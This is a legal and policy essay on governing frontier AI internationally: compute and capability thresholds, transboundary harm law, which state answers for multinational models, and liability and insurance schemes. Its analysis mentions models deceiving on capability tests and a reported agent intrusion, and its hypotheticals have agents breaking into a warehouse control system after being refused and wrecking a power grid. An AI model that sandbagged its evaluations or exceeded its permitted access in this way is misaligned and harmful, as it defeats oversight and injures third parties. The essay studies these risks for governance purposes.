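To keep a computing threshold effective, MIRI's drafters would restrict research that makes training more efficient. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and this is probably the hardest part of their draft to win support for. Without it, though, regulators would have to either monitor more and more people or accept that the threshold will become less effective each year.

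A fixed limit also covers more companies over time. The computing used in the most intensive training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, more than ten times the EU's limit of 10^25. A government that agreed to be responsible for a handful of companies would become responsible for dozens, while new and equally capable models fell below the limit.

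### What a test can trigger

A capability threshold avoids these problems because it applies to what a model can do, however little computing went into it. A regulator would list dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, helping to obtain weapons or making copies of itself, and choose a test and a failing score for each. Developers would run the tests at set points during training and again before release. If a model reached a failing score, its developer would face new duties, such as stronger security or a pause.

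A model's capability score depends heavily on how it is tested. Suppose a treaty requires a pause once a model can break into 10 of 20 simulated networks. Ardenia's institute tests Quillon's model, counts nine and lets the company release it. Belmora's institute then tests the released model with differently worded instructions and counts 12. The model is the same, and both institutes have done competent work. Scholefield and colleagues note that changes in wording can alter results significantly. They also report that some developers claim to get better performance out of their own models than outsiders can, though under such a treaty a developer would have an interest in a low score.

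Luca Righetti's warning about biology questions concerned models that pass a test. He is more confident about models that fail, since a model that cannot do the task is probably safe in that respect. But a failure is reassuring only if the testers got the model's best performance. This is a particular problem when testing for deception, because a model able to deceive could do so on the test. He suggests starting from evidence that would persuade a sceptic, such as a randomized trial of whether novices with an AI model get further towards a biological weapon than novices without one. Governments would give such a trial much more weight than a test score in their dealings with each other, but it would be slow, and few institutes would want to run one for every model.

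Miotti and Wasil, in a separate paper that Scholefield and colleagues discuss, would make developers prove that their systems are safe, ideally by explaining how those systems reach their conclusions. They accept that nobody can currently give such an explanation, and suggest broader risk assessments instead.

A more basic problem with capability tests is that prior authorization requires a decision before training, when there is no model to test. PauseAI tried to solve this by covering models "expected to exceed GPT-4" in capability, but concedes that capability is hard to predict and that a rule based on such predictions is hard to enforce. Tests during training can support continuing supervision, but they come too late to inform the decision to authorize the run.

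Some capability rules are so general that no test could settle a dispute about them. Miotti's draft bans human-level AI regardless of the computing power used, and defines it as AI with human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether companies already sell it. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no one could safely test. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who trains above its computing limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. This makes enforcement easier but is harsh on a company that miscounted its computing use, because the same draft permits military strikes against developers of superintelligence.

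MIRI's proposal also includes a more modest use of tests, which is the most promising one. The international agency would test models trained within the compute limits and use the results to decide whether to move those limits. The tests would only have to show that models trained with 10^23 FLOP can now do what once took 10^25, not that any one model is dangerous. The EU AI Act combines the two approaches differently. A developer above 10^25 FLOP may argue that its model does not pose the risks the law is aimed at, and the Commission may designate a smaller model that does.

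### Significant harm and disastrous harm

The International Law Commission set no numerical threshold in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, relying instead on the words "significant" and "disastrous" to describe the harm. It considered annexing a list of dangerous activities but decided against it because the list would be incomplete and new technology would soon make it obsolete.

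According to the International Law Commission's commentary, significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real detrimental effect on matters such as human health, industry, property, the environment or agriculture, and that effect must be measurable by objective standards. What counts as significant can change as knowledge does. The Commission did not define "disastrous", but it came closest when it described an ultra-hazardous activity as one whose danger rarely materializes but may be "grave" when it does, which is beyond significant, serious or substantial.

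Article 2 joins the two ideas by defining risk as the combined effect of how likely an accident is and how much damage it would do. The definition covers a range from activities with a high probability of significant harm, such as a factory whose routine discharges will spoil a neighbour's fishing, to activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, such as a nuclear reactor. It excludes activities with a very low probability of merely significant harm, because the Commission did not want to burden virtually every activity.

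The Medicare intrusion would probably not meet the standard even if the articles covered harm without physical consequences, because the agent only copied data. Services Australia presumably spent a measurable amount of staff time on the investigation, but that is hardly a real detrimental effect on the country's health, industry or property.

However, Article 2 concerns the risk of an activity, not the damage from one event, so the June incident is fairly good evidence of risk even though it is a weak basis for a damage claim. The activity here was letting capable agents pursue tasks with access to outside computers. The Commission expects judgments of risk to change, for example when an earthquake makes a safe reservoir dangerous. After the June intrusion and the July attack on Hugging Face, a properly informed observer could reasonably conclude that continued testing of this kind, without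 better containment, had a high probability of causing significant harm somewhere.

An unlikely catastrophe raises the opposite difficulty, because the harm would plainly be disastrous but its probability is hard to estimate. Suppose that a training run has one chance in 10,000 of producing a model that kills a million people. The Commission did not require anyone to multiply probability by harm, but the product, 100 expected deaths, suggests that the articles would cover such a run. The one in 10,000 is invented, however, and nobody can estimate the figure for a model that does not exist yet in the way that engineers estimate a reactor's chance of failure from the behaviour of its parts.

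Belmora could offer expert opinion instead. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They also cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization. Ardenia would point out that these figures concern the future of AI as a whole and do not give a probability for Quillon's next run.

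Ardenia could also argue that the chance of harm was too remote to count. The Commission excluded very low probabilities of significant harm but did not set a minimum probability for disasters. Belmora's better reply is that, under the commentary to Article 3, the duty of prevention requires a state to take appropriate measures to identify risky activities, and to keep doing so. A government that had never asked its developers what they were training could not easily claim that the danger was too small to notice.

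Whether the articles apply also depends on the cause of the catastrophe. Developers and governments worry about both misuse and malfunction. By analogy with the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles would probably not cover an epidemic that terrorists started with a model's help, but they are more likely to cover a disaster caused by the model's own malfunction.

### Which line could one state hold another to?

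Belmora's strongest complaint would be that Ardenia allowed a training run above a stated number of FLOP without a licence. Belmora would need to prove which chips were used, for how long and how heavily, and then compare the total computation with the limit. It would not have to show that the model was dangerous or that anyone in Ardenia had been careless.

The level of the limit determines whether Belmora can get that evidence by itself. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s. On the assumptions used for Quillon, a facility of that size reaches 10^25 FLOP in a month, while 1,000 chips reach 10^24. A limit near the EU's therefore roughly matches what foreign governments can detect, but a 10^24 ban depends on inspectors and on the compulsory declaration of much smaller clusters.

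Even when other states can see a data centre, they cannot tell from that whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one for customers. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need physical access at first to tell the difference. A treaty could partly make up for this by requiring the host state to keep records for every large facility and produce them on request. Belmora would then need only grounds for suspicion, and Ardenia's failure to explain would itself be a breach.

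A capability limit gives Belmora less evidence before release, because only Quillon and Ardenia's institute have the model. Belmora could still hold Ardenia to a procedure, since documents can prove whether Ardenia required the tests, kept the results and acted on them. Ardenia could make the stronger-sounding promise that no Ardenian company will train a model able to carry out a serious cyberattack, but a breach would be harder to prove because each side would present its own test scores.

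Risk of harm is the easiest of the three to agree on but the hardest to enforce before anything has happened. Governments can promise to prevent significant harm without settling any technical question, then argue for years about how likely the harm is. Enforcement is easier after an accident, because the victim can measure the damage and may be able to trace the intruder through its own computer logs. A harm threshold therefore suits a rule on compensation much better than a rule on licensing.

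A treaty could use a FLOP limit for licensing and keep the general duty to prevent harm for models below it. If the treaty also made states directly responsible for what developers do, the limit would decide whose conduct counted as the state's own. A clause that covered only models above the limit would leave out a smaller model that Quillon built for its agents. It would also release Ardenia from responsibility as more efficient training brought capable models under the limit, without any government voting for the change. A safer clause would attach responsibility to the developer. Once Quillon had trained one model above the limit, Ardenia would answer for all of its AI work, much as a state answers for everything its space companies do in orbit.

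## Which state would answer for a model built and used in several countries?

A clause that made Ardenia answer for all of Quillon's AI work would be easy to apply if Quillon did everything in Ardenia. But a developer can rent chips in one country, license its model to a firm in another and have customers in a third. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty does not settle which of those countries would be "the appropriate State" to authorize and supervise the developer.

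The responsible state is easier to identify for a satellite than for an AI model. A launch happens in one place, one control centre usually steers the satellite, and the states involved in a launch must agree which of them will register the object. A trained model is a file that can run in ten countries at once and that other firms can alter, and no register links a copy to a state.

Even in space, it can be hard to tell which state should answer for a multinational venture. Robison, in *Changing Responsibility for a Changing Environment* (2020), gives the example of Sea Launch, which launched rockets from a floating platform. The company was registered in the Cayman Islands, a British territory, and its partners were Boeing (40%) and firms from Russia (25%), Norway (20%) and Ukraine (15%). By Robison's count, the usual tests would point to all four partners' countries, the customer's country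 and possibly Britain.

The treaty refers to the "appropriate" state in the singular, but Robison warns that if only one state can qualify, companies will choose the one that suits them. He would instead ask which government actually controls the company. Returning to that test, the ordinary one under Article 8, would defeat the purpose of an AI clause, because governments rarely direct a frontier developer's work.

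### The state of the software developer

In an essay for McGill, Wedenig assigns responsibility for AI aboard spacecraft to the state where the software developer is located. He reasons that writing such software on Earth is itself a space activity because its purpose lies in space. He considers it a "national" activity of the state with jurisdiction and control over the developer on its territory, since only that state can effectively authorize and supervise the work.

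Wedenig limits the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems that solve one kind of problem. In a footnote he accepts that a team spread over several countries could make several states responsible, but he does not discuss this further, and it is the main issue for general-purpose models. His reasoning is also weaker for these models, because the country that hosts a data centre can check how a developer uses the chips, and the country where a model runs can order the servers shut down.

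### One model, four countries

Suppose Corvane, a company incorporated in Delaware and run from California, rents chips in the United Arab Emirates for a three-month training run. It keeps the finished weights in the United States and licenses a copy to Tanjong, a firm in Singapore. Tanjong trains the model further and sells an agent built on it, which runs on Tanjong's servers. A freight company in Fremantle, Australia, uses the agent to book cold storage. When a warehouse rejects a booking, the agent breaks into the warehouse's control system and switches off the refrigeration, ruining a stock of vaccines.

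| Link | Law that supports it | State that would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Corporate nationality | United States for Corvane, Singapore for Tanjong |
| Place of training | Territorial jurisdiction | United Arab Emirates for the main run, Singapore for the further training |
| Place where the model runs | Territorial jurisdiction | Singapore |
| Place of deployment | Effects on a state's territory | Australia |
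| Control of chips and weights | Control, exercised through licensing and export law | United States for the chips and Corvane's weights, Singapore for Tanjong's copy |

Incorporation is the easiest link to prove. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice treated a company as a national of the country where it is incorporated and has its registered office. States can regulate their nationals abroad, and Robison notes that Britain's space law already covers British companies on that basis. But the United States could not send inspectors into an Emirati data centre without permission, and Corvane could weaken the link by training its model through an Emirati subsidiary.

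The encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages* counts both a company's state of nationality and the state from whose territory it operates as "national" states under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. It presumes that a national state will usually also be the "appropriate" state, but this does not help to choose between the two national states.

Holding the state where a model was trained responsible has firmer legal support, because Emirati officials can enter the data centre. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that national rules tied to computing power could include pre-approvals and reports on data-centre use, with an international agency to harmonize and monitor them. Such reports would tell a host country a lot about the training run but little about what happened to the model afterwards, and the country could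 do nothing about the weights once Corvane had taken them home. A launching state is in a similar position, since it stays liable for a satellite even after a foreign company takes over the controls. A country that earned only rent from a data centre might refuse to host frontier training runs if it had to remain liable for the models.

The government of the country where a model runs can stop it. Singapore could order Tanjong to shut the agent down, much as a government can send officials into a satellite's control centre. But Tanjong could move the agent to servers in another country overnight, and responsibility would move to that country.

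Corvane might object that its model was only a component of Tanjong's product. Space law gives this objection some support. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, notes that the home state of a company that makes a faulty AI component is not a "launching State", so the victim would have to pursue that state under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which has no procedure for compensation. Li would widen the definition to include that state, because it may have had some influence over how the AI was developed, but he doubts that it is fair to blame a state for decisions an AI system makes independently. The argument about influence is more persuasive in Corvane's case, because the United States could have required tests before Corvane licensed the model, when Singapore and Australia had no access to it.

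Basing responsibility on control of chips would place it on far too few governments. The Institute for Law & AI describes a possible regime in which the US government would license the hardware for frontier AI and the creation and dissemination of frontier systems. A government with all those powers could hardly deny that it was able to supervise Corvane. But if control of chips were enough on its own, the United States would also answer for foreign developers whose only American connection was their hardware. Control of the weights is a better basis for responsibility, because whoever holds the only copies can withdraw the model.

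Holding a state responsible for a model because the model is deployed there would give an absurd result. If a foreign model deployed in Australia caused harm there, Australia would have to answer for its own injury. Effects on a country's territory are a reason to let that country regulate foreigners, but that is a separate question from which state is responsible for the harm.

### What "jurisdiction or control" would decide

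Environmental treaties and declarations commonly oblige each state to prevent harm from activities within its "jurisdiction or control", without choosing a particular link between the state and the activity. This formula appears in the Stockholm Declaration of 1972 and the Rio Declaration of 1992. The fullest explanation of it is in the International Law Commission's commentary to its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm.

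Under the commentary, territory is conclusive evidence of jurisdiction, and territorial jurisdiction prevails when several states have a claim. One exception is a foreign ship passing through a country's territorial sea, for which the flag state must comply instead. A state also has jurisdiction over activities abroad that international law allows it to regulate, such as those of its nationals. When several states have jurisdiction at once, they must comply individually and, "when appropriate", jointly.

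In the Fremantle case, the formula would divide responsibility by activity. The Emirates would answer for the main training run, because its territorial claim prevails over the American claim based on Corvane's nationality. Singapore would answer for the further training and for the agent's operation. The United States would answer for what Corvane did there, including its safety tests and its decision to license the model. The Commission's definition of the state of origin also covers the place where activities "are planned". This probably refers to activities that have not yet begun, though read literally it would also make the United States responsible for the Emirati run.

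Australia would then have to show which activity created the danger. If Tanjong's further training removed safeguards, its claim would be against Singapore. If the original model already tended to break into computers when refused, the claim would be against the United States for letting Corvane license it without adequate tests. Most of the evidence would be in the two companies' records. Because the formula requires only due diligence, Australia would also have to prove that a government had been careless.

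"Control" adds much less than it seems to, because the Commission meant a state's power in fact over a place or activity where it has no lawful jurisdiction, as in an occupation. Its main example was South Africa's continued rule over Namibia. A company's possession of model weights is not control in this sense, and neither is an American export licence for chips. In a 2017 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a broader view of cross-border environmental harm and looked at whether a state had effective control over the activities that caused it. An AI treaty that used the word without defining it would invite a dispute over which meaning applied.

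### When the weights are public

If Corvane had published the weights for anyone to download, Tanjong would need no licence, and Corvane might never learn that the firm existed. Corvane could not withdraw the model, repair its safeguards or inspect anyone's logs. The United States could still supervise Corvane, but nobody would supervise later uses of the model unless the users' own governments did, and they would first have to find the users.

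Regulators cannot easily attribute harm from such models to the company that provided them, according to *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), which came out of an expert meeting convened by an Oxford research group. The paper recommends offering developers free evaluations and safety certification to draw them into the regulatory system. This might improve a model before release, but it would not give anyone a way to supervise the copies afterwards.

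Direct responsibility would not fill this gap either. On the attribution reading of Article VI, the United States would answer for Corvane's act of publishing, but a Singaporean stranger's use of the file would not be an American activity. Australia would have a claim against the United States only if Corvane had broken a treaty rule on publishing, or if the United States had failed to authorize the release properly. Publication therefore needs an authorization separate from the licence to train, because it is the last point at which a government can refuse. The Institute for Law & AI describes a regime with a dissemination licence that would provide this authorization.

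A stricter treaty could make the publisher's state answer for whatever any copy of a model does, as a launching state answers for a dead satellite that nobody can steer. But other people can copy a published model and alter it to attack a hospital, which they cannot do with a dead satellite. A government facing such a rule would probably ban the publication of capable models. That would be a real loss, since Caputo and colleagues describe open models as generally transparent and as accessible to users who cannot afford proprietary ones.

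### One responsible state or several?

If a single state were responsible, Corvane would apply to one regulator and Australia would know where to complain. The main danger, which Robison identifies, is that a developer could move its incorporation to a country with lighter rules. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia partly for this reason.

Under joint responsibility, Corvane could not escape US oversight merely by training its models elsewhere, and the Emirates would also have a reason to ask questions. But each government might assume that another was checking, and Corvane could face contradictory conditions from three regulators. The general law of state responsibility lets an injured state bring a claim against each state responsible for the same wrongful act, but how those states should share the damages is a separate question.

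It would probably be better to give each developer a lead state and give other states narrower duties. The lead state would be where the company has its headquarters and senior staff, since these are harder to move than a registration. It would authorize training and publication, supervise the company and answer for its conduct. A country hosting the chips would have to check for the lead state's licence before a large training run and stop the run if the lead state withdrew the licence. A firm that substantially modified a model would count as a developer and have its own lead state.

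In the Fremantle case, Singapore would answer for Tanjong and the United States for Corvane. The Emirates would answer only if it had allowed an unlicensed run. This follows Wedenig's answer for the developer and extends it to multinational work, which he left open. However, a lead state that refused to join the treaty would owe nothing under it.

### Regulating foreign developers from the place of harm

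Caputo and colleagues suggest how a country could protect itself without such a treaty. They proposed a clause for a planned British law on frontier AI, which would cover companies, including foreign ones, whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, and keep the power to prevent harm directly in emergencies. Caputo and colleagues present the clause as a backstop, and warn against going too far in asserting British power abroad.

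The legal basis is the effect on British territory. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice allowed Turkey to prosecute a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas, partly because the collision had killed people aboard a Turkish vessel. Many lawyers now accept jurisdiction based on effects, though they disagree about its limits. The word "substantial" would help keep the British clause within those limits. The International Law Commission treats substantial harm as worse than significant harm, so a state might have a duty to prevent some harms that would not trigger the clause.

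If Australia had a similar law, it could demand evidence of testing from Corvane and Tanjong before the agent reached Fremantle, or accept American and Singaporean assurances instead. It could fine either company's Australian business and order local customers to stop using the agent. It could not force a company with no staff or assets in Australia to comply, and it would be unlikely to succeed against an anonymous user of published weights abroad. The law also would not make the United States or Singapore owe Australia anything, because an effects clause applies to the company and not to its government.

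Britain has not enacted the proposal. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, the government was unwilling in September 2026 to back MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban the development of superintelligence, but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

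## Who would pay for damage, and would fault have to be proved?

A law based on effects would let Britain or Australia fine a foreign developer, but the fine would go to the government and not to the people the developer harmed, so compensation needs its own rules. Space law makes the state pay. Nuclear law makes the company that runs the reactor pay first and adds some public money. In most other industries, the company alone pays under national law. A treaty on AI could follow any of these models.

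### One blackout, three ways to pay

Suppose Quillon, the Ardenian developer, now sells agents built on a larger model, trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. An agent running on Quillon's servers breaks into the control system of Belmora's electricity grid and wrecks equipment that takes weeks to replace. People die, and the total loss is $40 billion. Quillon can pay at most $10 billion, including its insurance. Assume for now that the whole loss qualifies for compensation and that nobody disputes the cause.

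If an AI treaty copied the Liability Convention's rule for damage on the ground, Belmora would claim the full $40 billion from Ardenia without proving that anyone was careless. Stephan Hobe, a contributor to *Space Liability* by Bratu, Makapela and colleagues, says a state's liability under space law is unlimited in principle. Ardenia could then recover $10 billion from Quillon if a licence or national law gave it that right, and Ardenia's taxpayers would pay the other $30 billion.

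Under the most generous form of the nuclear approach, the victims would claim from Quillon first, again without proving fault, and Ardenia would cover the remaining $30 billion. If only Quillon paid, the victims would bear that $30 billion themselves. They would receive nothing if the law required proof of fault and they could not provide it.

| Arrangement (billions of dollars) | Quillon pays | Ardenia pays | Victims bear |
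|---|---|---|---|
| State pays, then recovers what it can from the company | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| State pays and has no right to recover | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Company pays first, state covers all the rest | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Only the company pays, without proof of fault | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Only the company pays, and victims cannot prove fault | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Ardenia loses $30 billion whether it pays first and then seeks repayment from Quillon or tops up what Quillon has paid. The two approaches are quite different for a factory owner in Belmora. Under a treaty copied from the Liability Convention, she receives nothing unless her government takes up the claim, and her government may settle for less than she lost. Under the nuclear approach, she can sue Quillon herself, but probably in an Ardenian court and alongside thousands of others.

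The definition of damage matters almost as much as the choice of arrangement. According to Li, lawyers increasingly agree that the Liability Convention covers direct damage but are divided over indirect damage. Suppose Belmora loses $15 billion from injuries and wrecked property and $25 billion from lost business. If a claims commission rejected the claim for lost business, Ardenia would owe $15 billion and recover $10 billion from Quillon, so it would pay $5 billion itself. Belmora's firms would bear the other $25 billion. A drafter who wants state liability to cover blackouts therefore has to write lost income into the treaty.

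### Public money with a ceiling

In the 1950s American companies hesitated to build nuclear reactors. An accident could cost more than a company owned, insurers could not predict the damage, and the government did not want to take on unlimited liability for private businesses (Tran 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*). The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy private insurance and backed it with federal money. An amendment in 1975 made all operators contribute after a major accident at any one plant, which essentially forces them to insure each other, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

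*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a similar structure for AI catastrophes. It puts the American nuclear layers at about $500 million from insurers and $13 billion from the industry, with the government above that. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the Price-Anderson Act caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Beyond the cap, the Act commits Congress only to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary, so any government payment to victims would depend on a later vote.

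With the same layers in Ardenia, insurers would pay $0.5 billion of Belmora's loss and AI developers would jointly pay $13 billion. Payment of the other $26.5 billion would depend on Ardenia's parliament. If six frontier developers shared the industry's layer equally, Quillon would pay about $2.2 billion, less than a quarter of what it could afford. The cap would protect the rest of Quillon's money while its victims went without full compensation. American nuclear operators can spread their layer over more than 90 reactors, but there are too few frontier developers to spread theirs as widely. A careful rival would also owe $2.2 billion for Quillon's accident. It would resent this, but the prospect might lead it to press Quillon to improve safety beforehand.

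The international nuclear conventions work in much the same way. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make a reactor's operator liable without proof of fault and generally protect its suppliers from claims. They require the operator to hold insurance or other financial security, and let states cap the operator's liability. The Brussels Supplementary Convention adds public money, first from the state where the reactor is located and then from all members jointly. Even after amendments that took effect in 2022, the Paris and Brussels conventions guarantee no more than €1.5 billion, less than 5% of Belmora's loss.

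The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss from hazardous activities set no fixed ceiling. They say a state should make operators liable without proof of fault, require them to hold financial security, and in appropriate cases set up industry-wide funds. If that is not enough, the state should ensure that more money is available. Ardenia could raise the $30 billion through a levy on AI companies instead of paying it from its own budget, but it would be expected to make sure the money was found. The principles are not binding, and they have the same scope as the Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, so a blackout caused by software would probably fall outside both.

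### A bill that leaves the state out

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) introduced the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that any US state could enact. The bill comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. American courts already hold people liable without fault for such activities, and the usual example is blasting with explosives.

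The bill applies only to catastrophic harm, which it defines as harm caused by an AI model that results in any of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the US state's security, economic stability, public health or safety;
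- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

The deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over 12 months across all of one developer's models. A chatbot that contributed to 100 separate deaths in a year would qualify if the claimants could prove that it caused them. If there were fewer than 100, the claimants would have to rely on ordinary law, which the bill leaves in place.

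Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the entire loss and could then seek a share from the others. The bill sets the threshold for a frontier developer at 10^26 FLOP, in square brackets so that a legislature can change it. Cloud hosts, universities, ordinary users and businesses that only deploy the model would be exempt, unless they are frontier developers or under the same management as one. A developer could not escape liability by arguing that the model acted autonomously. If it published the weights, it would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or derivative.

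In its summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' labs. It also objects that developers use contracts to shift liability onto small firms with little ability to test or repair the model. The bill would void such contract terms.

Quillon's blackout would meet the definition, since it did far more than $1 billion of property damage. The bill does not require the victim to be American. It applies if the model was commercially available in the US state that enacted it, so a Belmoran could sue there under the bill as written. In practice, an American court might well decline to hear a dispute between a Belmoran and an Ardenian company. The claim would be much stronger against an American developer.

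The bill has no cap on damages, no duty to insure and no public fund. Liability under it would bankrupt Quillon and leave $30 billion in damages unpaid. The bill's findings state that such harm can exceed what any victim could absorb or insure against, yet victims could recover no more than the developers owned. Joint liability would let them recover more only if a richer developer had also worked on the model.

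OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would move the law in the opposite direction. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would protect developers from liability for critical harms if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Its threshold for critical harm, 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, is almost the same as the Future of Life Institute's. Under such a rule, a developer that was merely careless and had published its reports could leave its victims to bear the whole $40 billion.

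### What the treaty drafts provide

Where the AI treaty proposals deal with compensation, they leave it to national law. Trager and colleagues describe their certification scheme as extending "a standards, licensing, and liability regime" to the global level, but the liability would fall on companies. The plan does not require one state to compensate another. National regulators would harmonize their liability rules, and legislatures would pass new penalties for firms that break standards on development and release. Trager and colleagues point out that existing American law is a weak basis for this, because victims of many potential harms might not be able to establish standing, the right to bring a case. Llerena's treaty proposal also relies on national civil and criminal law.

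MIRI's draft, Scholefield and colleagues' treaty outline and ControlAI's plan for a regulator concentrate on stopping dangerous development, and none of the measures they describe would compensate victims. The omission is understandable in MIRI's case, since its drafters expect superintelligence to kill everyone, leaving nobody to compensate. It is a larger gap in the designs also meant to deal with cyberattacks, which governments already suffer and survive.

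White's proposal on hackers therefore remains the closest equivalent to the Liability Convention outside space, but he left open the standard of liability and the kinds of damage covered. A government that wanted state liability for AI would have to draft most of the rule itself.

### Why charge a state that did nothing wrong?

In 2016 the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in detail for strict state liability for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding each time. Such a weapon might kill civilians without anyone intending it or being reckless, in which case no individual has committed a war crime. Crootof proposed a separate category of "war torts", serious violations of the laws of war for which a state owes reparation whether or not any person is guilty.

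She relies largely on domestic tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. When a weapon acts unpredictably, the harm it does is nearly impossible to trace to anyone's lack of care. A negligence rule also lets a careful actor avoid liability, even if it had no good reason to undertake the activity at all. Strict liability makes the actor consider how often to do something dangerous as well as how carefully to do it. Von der Dunk gives similar reasons for the strictness of the Liability Convention.

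Crootof also argued that states are more reluctant to admit blame than to pay. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The United States never admitted fault, but in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. If this is typical, governments may find liability without fault easier to accept than a rule that labels them wrongdoers.

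The analogy is weaker for frontier AI, because a state chooses to buy and use its weapons, whereas Ardenia only hosts Quillon. Making Ardenia pay needs a further justification, and there are two good ones. The simpler is that Quillon cannot pay for a loss larger than its assets. Either a government pays the rest or the victims do, and it is hard to see why Belmorans should bear the cost of an industry that enriches Ardenia.

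The other justification is that liability would give states an incentive to prevent damage. Suppose the chance of a blackout like Belmora's is 1% a year, and that strict inspection would halve it. If Ardenia were liable for the $30 billion that Quillon could not pay, inspection would save it an average of $150 million a year, enough to pay for a very good regulator. If only Quillon were liable, inspection would save Ardenia's treasury nothing, and the victims, who live abroad, would have no vote in Ardenia. Quillon's incentive is also too weak, because it can lose no more than $10 billion however much damage it does.

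### Finding the cause

Absolute liability removes the need to prove fault, but the victim must still prove what caused the damage. This is much easier with a satellite, which leaves wreckage, than with an AI-assisted attack. Suppose criminals attacked Belmora's grid after finding a weakness with Quillon's model, writing the code with a second company's model and buying a password from a corrupt engineer. Both models and the engineer contributed to the damage, and the criminals caused it deliberately.

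Li explains that under the Liability Convention, when a space object has several launching states, a victim can claim the whole sum from any of them. The states then divide the cost by fault, or equally if they cannot apportion the fault. Applying the same rule to AI would spare Belmora from working out how much each model contributed, but it might also make Ardenia owe $40 billion because Quillon's model had supplied one step that a search engine could have supplied. Tran adds that errors in a widely used model spread through the products other firms build on it, so the victim may not know whose model was involved.

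A treaty could shift the burden of proof. Tran describes reforms and proposals to presume an AI system defective or dangerous unless its developer shows otherwise. In a claim between states, the presumption could depend on records. If Belmora showed that the attack probably came through Quillon's agents, and Ardenia could not produce the logs, a claims commission would presume that Quillon's agents were the cause. This rule would give Ardenia a strong reason to require logs, but it would not help when criminals ran a published model on their own computers.

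Fault could also matter as a defence, as it does in the Liability Convention when the claimant's side was grossly negligent. Ardenia would surely argue that Belmora was grossly negligent because it had protected its grid with an old password. A treaty on cyber damage that kept this defence would lead to long arguments about the victim's security, so drafters might reasonably limit it to intentional acts by the claimant's side.

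### Would companies take more risks?

Compensating victims with public money can make AI companies less careful. Tran warns that it may leave the public bearing the losses while companies keep the profits, and may encourage governments to relax their rules. She accepts the case for paying victims without proof of fault, but reports that far fewer scholars support full state funding, except where governments are deeply involved in the risky activity or benefit directly from it. International funds compensated people injured by Covid vaccines on the grounds that mass vaccination is a public good, and she doubts that AI is one in the same way.

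Much of the danger that developers will rely on the state to pay already exists without a treaty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses "charity hazard" to describe how expecting a government rescue makes a company less willing to protect itself. The hazard would arise in frontier AI only if a catastrophe were large enough to force an emergency response and the industry seemed too important to let fail. Japanese law made Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant, liable without limit for the 2011 accident, but the company could not meet the claims alone. The government set up a body to finance the payments and then took control of the company. A state that expects to step in like this may as well set the terms beforehand.

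Ardenia can set the terms of its guarantee so that Quillon still bears most of the ordinary cost. It could require Quillon to reimburse it up to the limit of the company's assets, charge a yearly fee for the guarantee and make insurance a condition of the licence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the American nuclear scheme has brought the government a modest net profit. It also suggests that a government could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of AI models to help them price the risk better.

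Governments already protect themselves in space by requiring companies to carry insurance. Lulu Makapela, writing in Bratu and colleagues' collection, says that states need to require it so that they do not end up with their companies' debts. She also warns that the cost of insurance can keep newcomers out, particularly in developing countries. This is less of a worry for frontier AI, since a company that can afford 10^26 FLOP of compute can afford a premium.

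A more serious limit of compulsory insurance is that no insurer is likely to write a $40 billion policy against an agent's behaviour. Insurers provide only about $500 million for an American nuclear accident, although they have decades of experience and a good understanding of how reactors fail. Tran reports that major insurers have begun to cover some losses from generative AI, such as chatbot errors, but private insurance works best when the harm is foreseeable and bounded. Compulsory insurance would pay for most small accidents and give the insurer a financial reason to inspect Quillon, but it would cover only a small part of a blackout on Belmora's scale.

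### Harm that nobody can repay

If an AI system killed a large part of humanity, no payment could make up for it, and there might be no court, claimant or treasury left. A developer or government that expects never to pay compensation has no financial reason to avoid the disaster. This is the weakest point of every compensation scheme, because the worst outcomes most need preventing.

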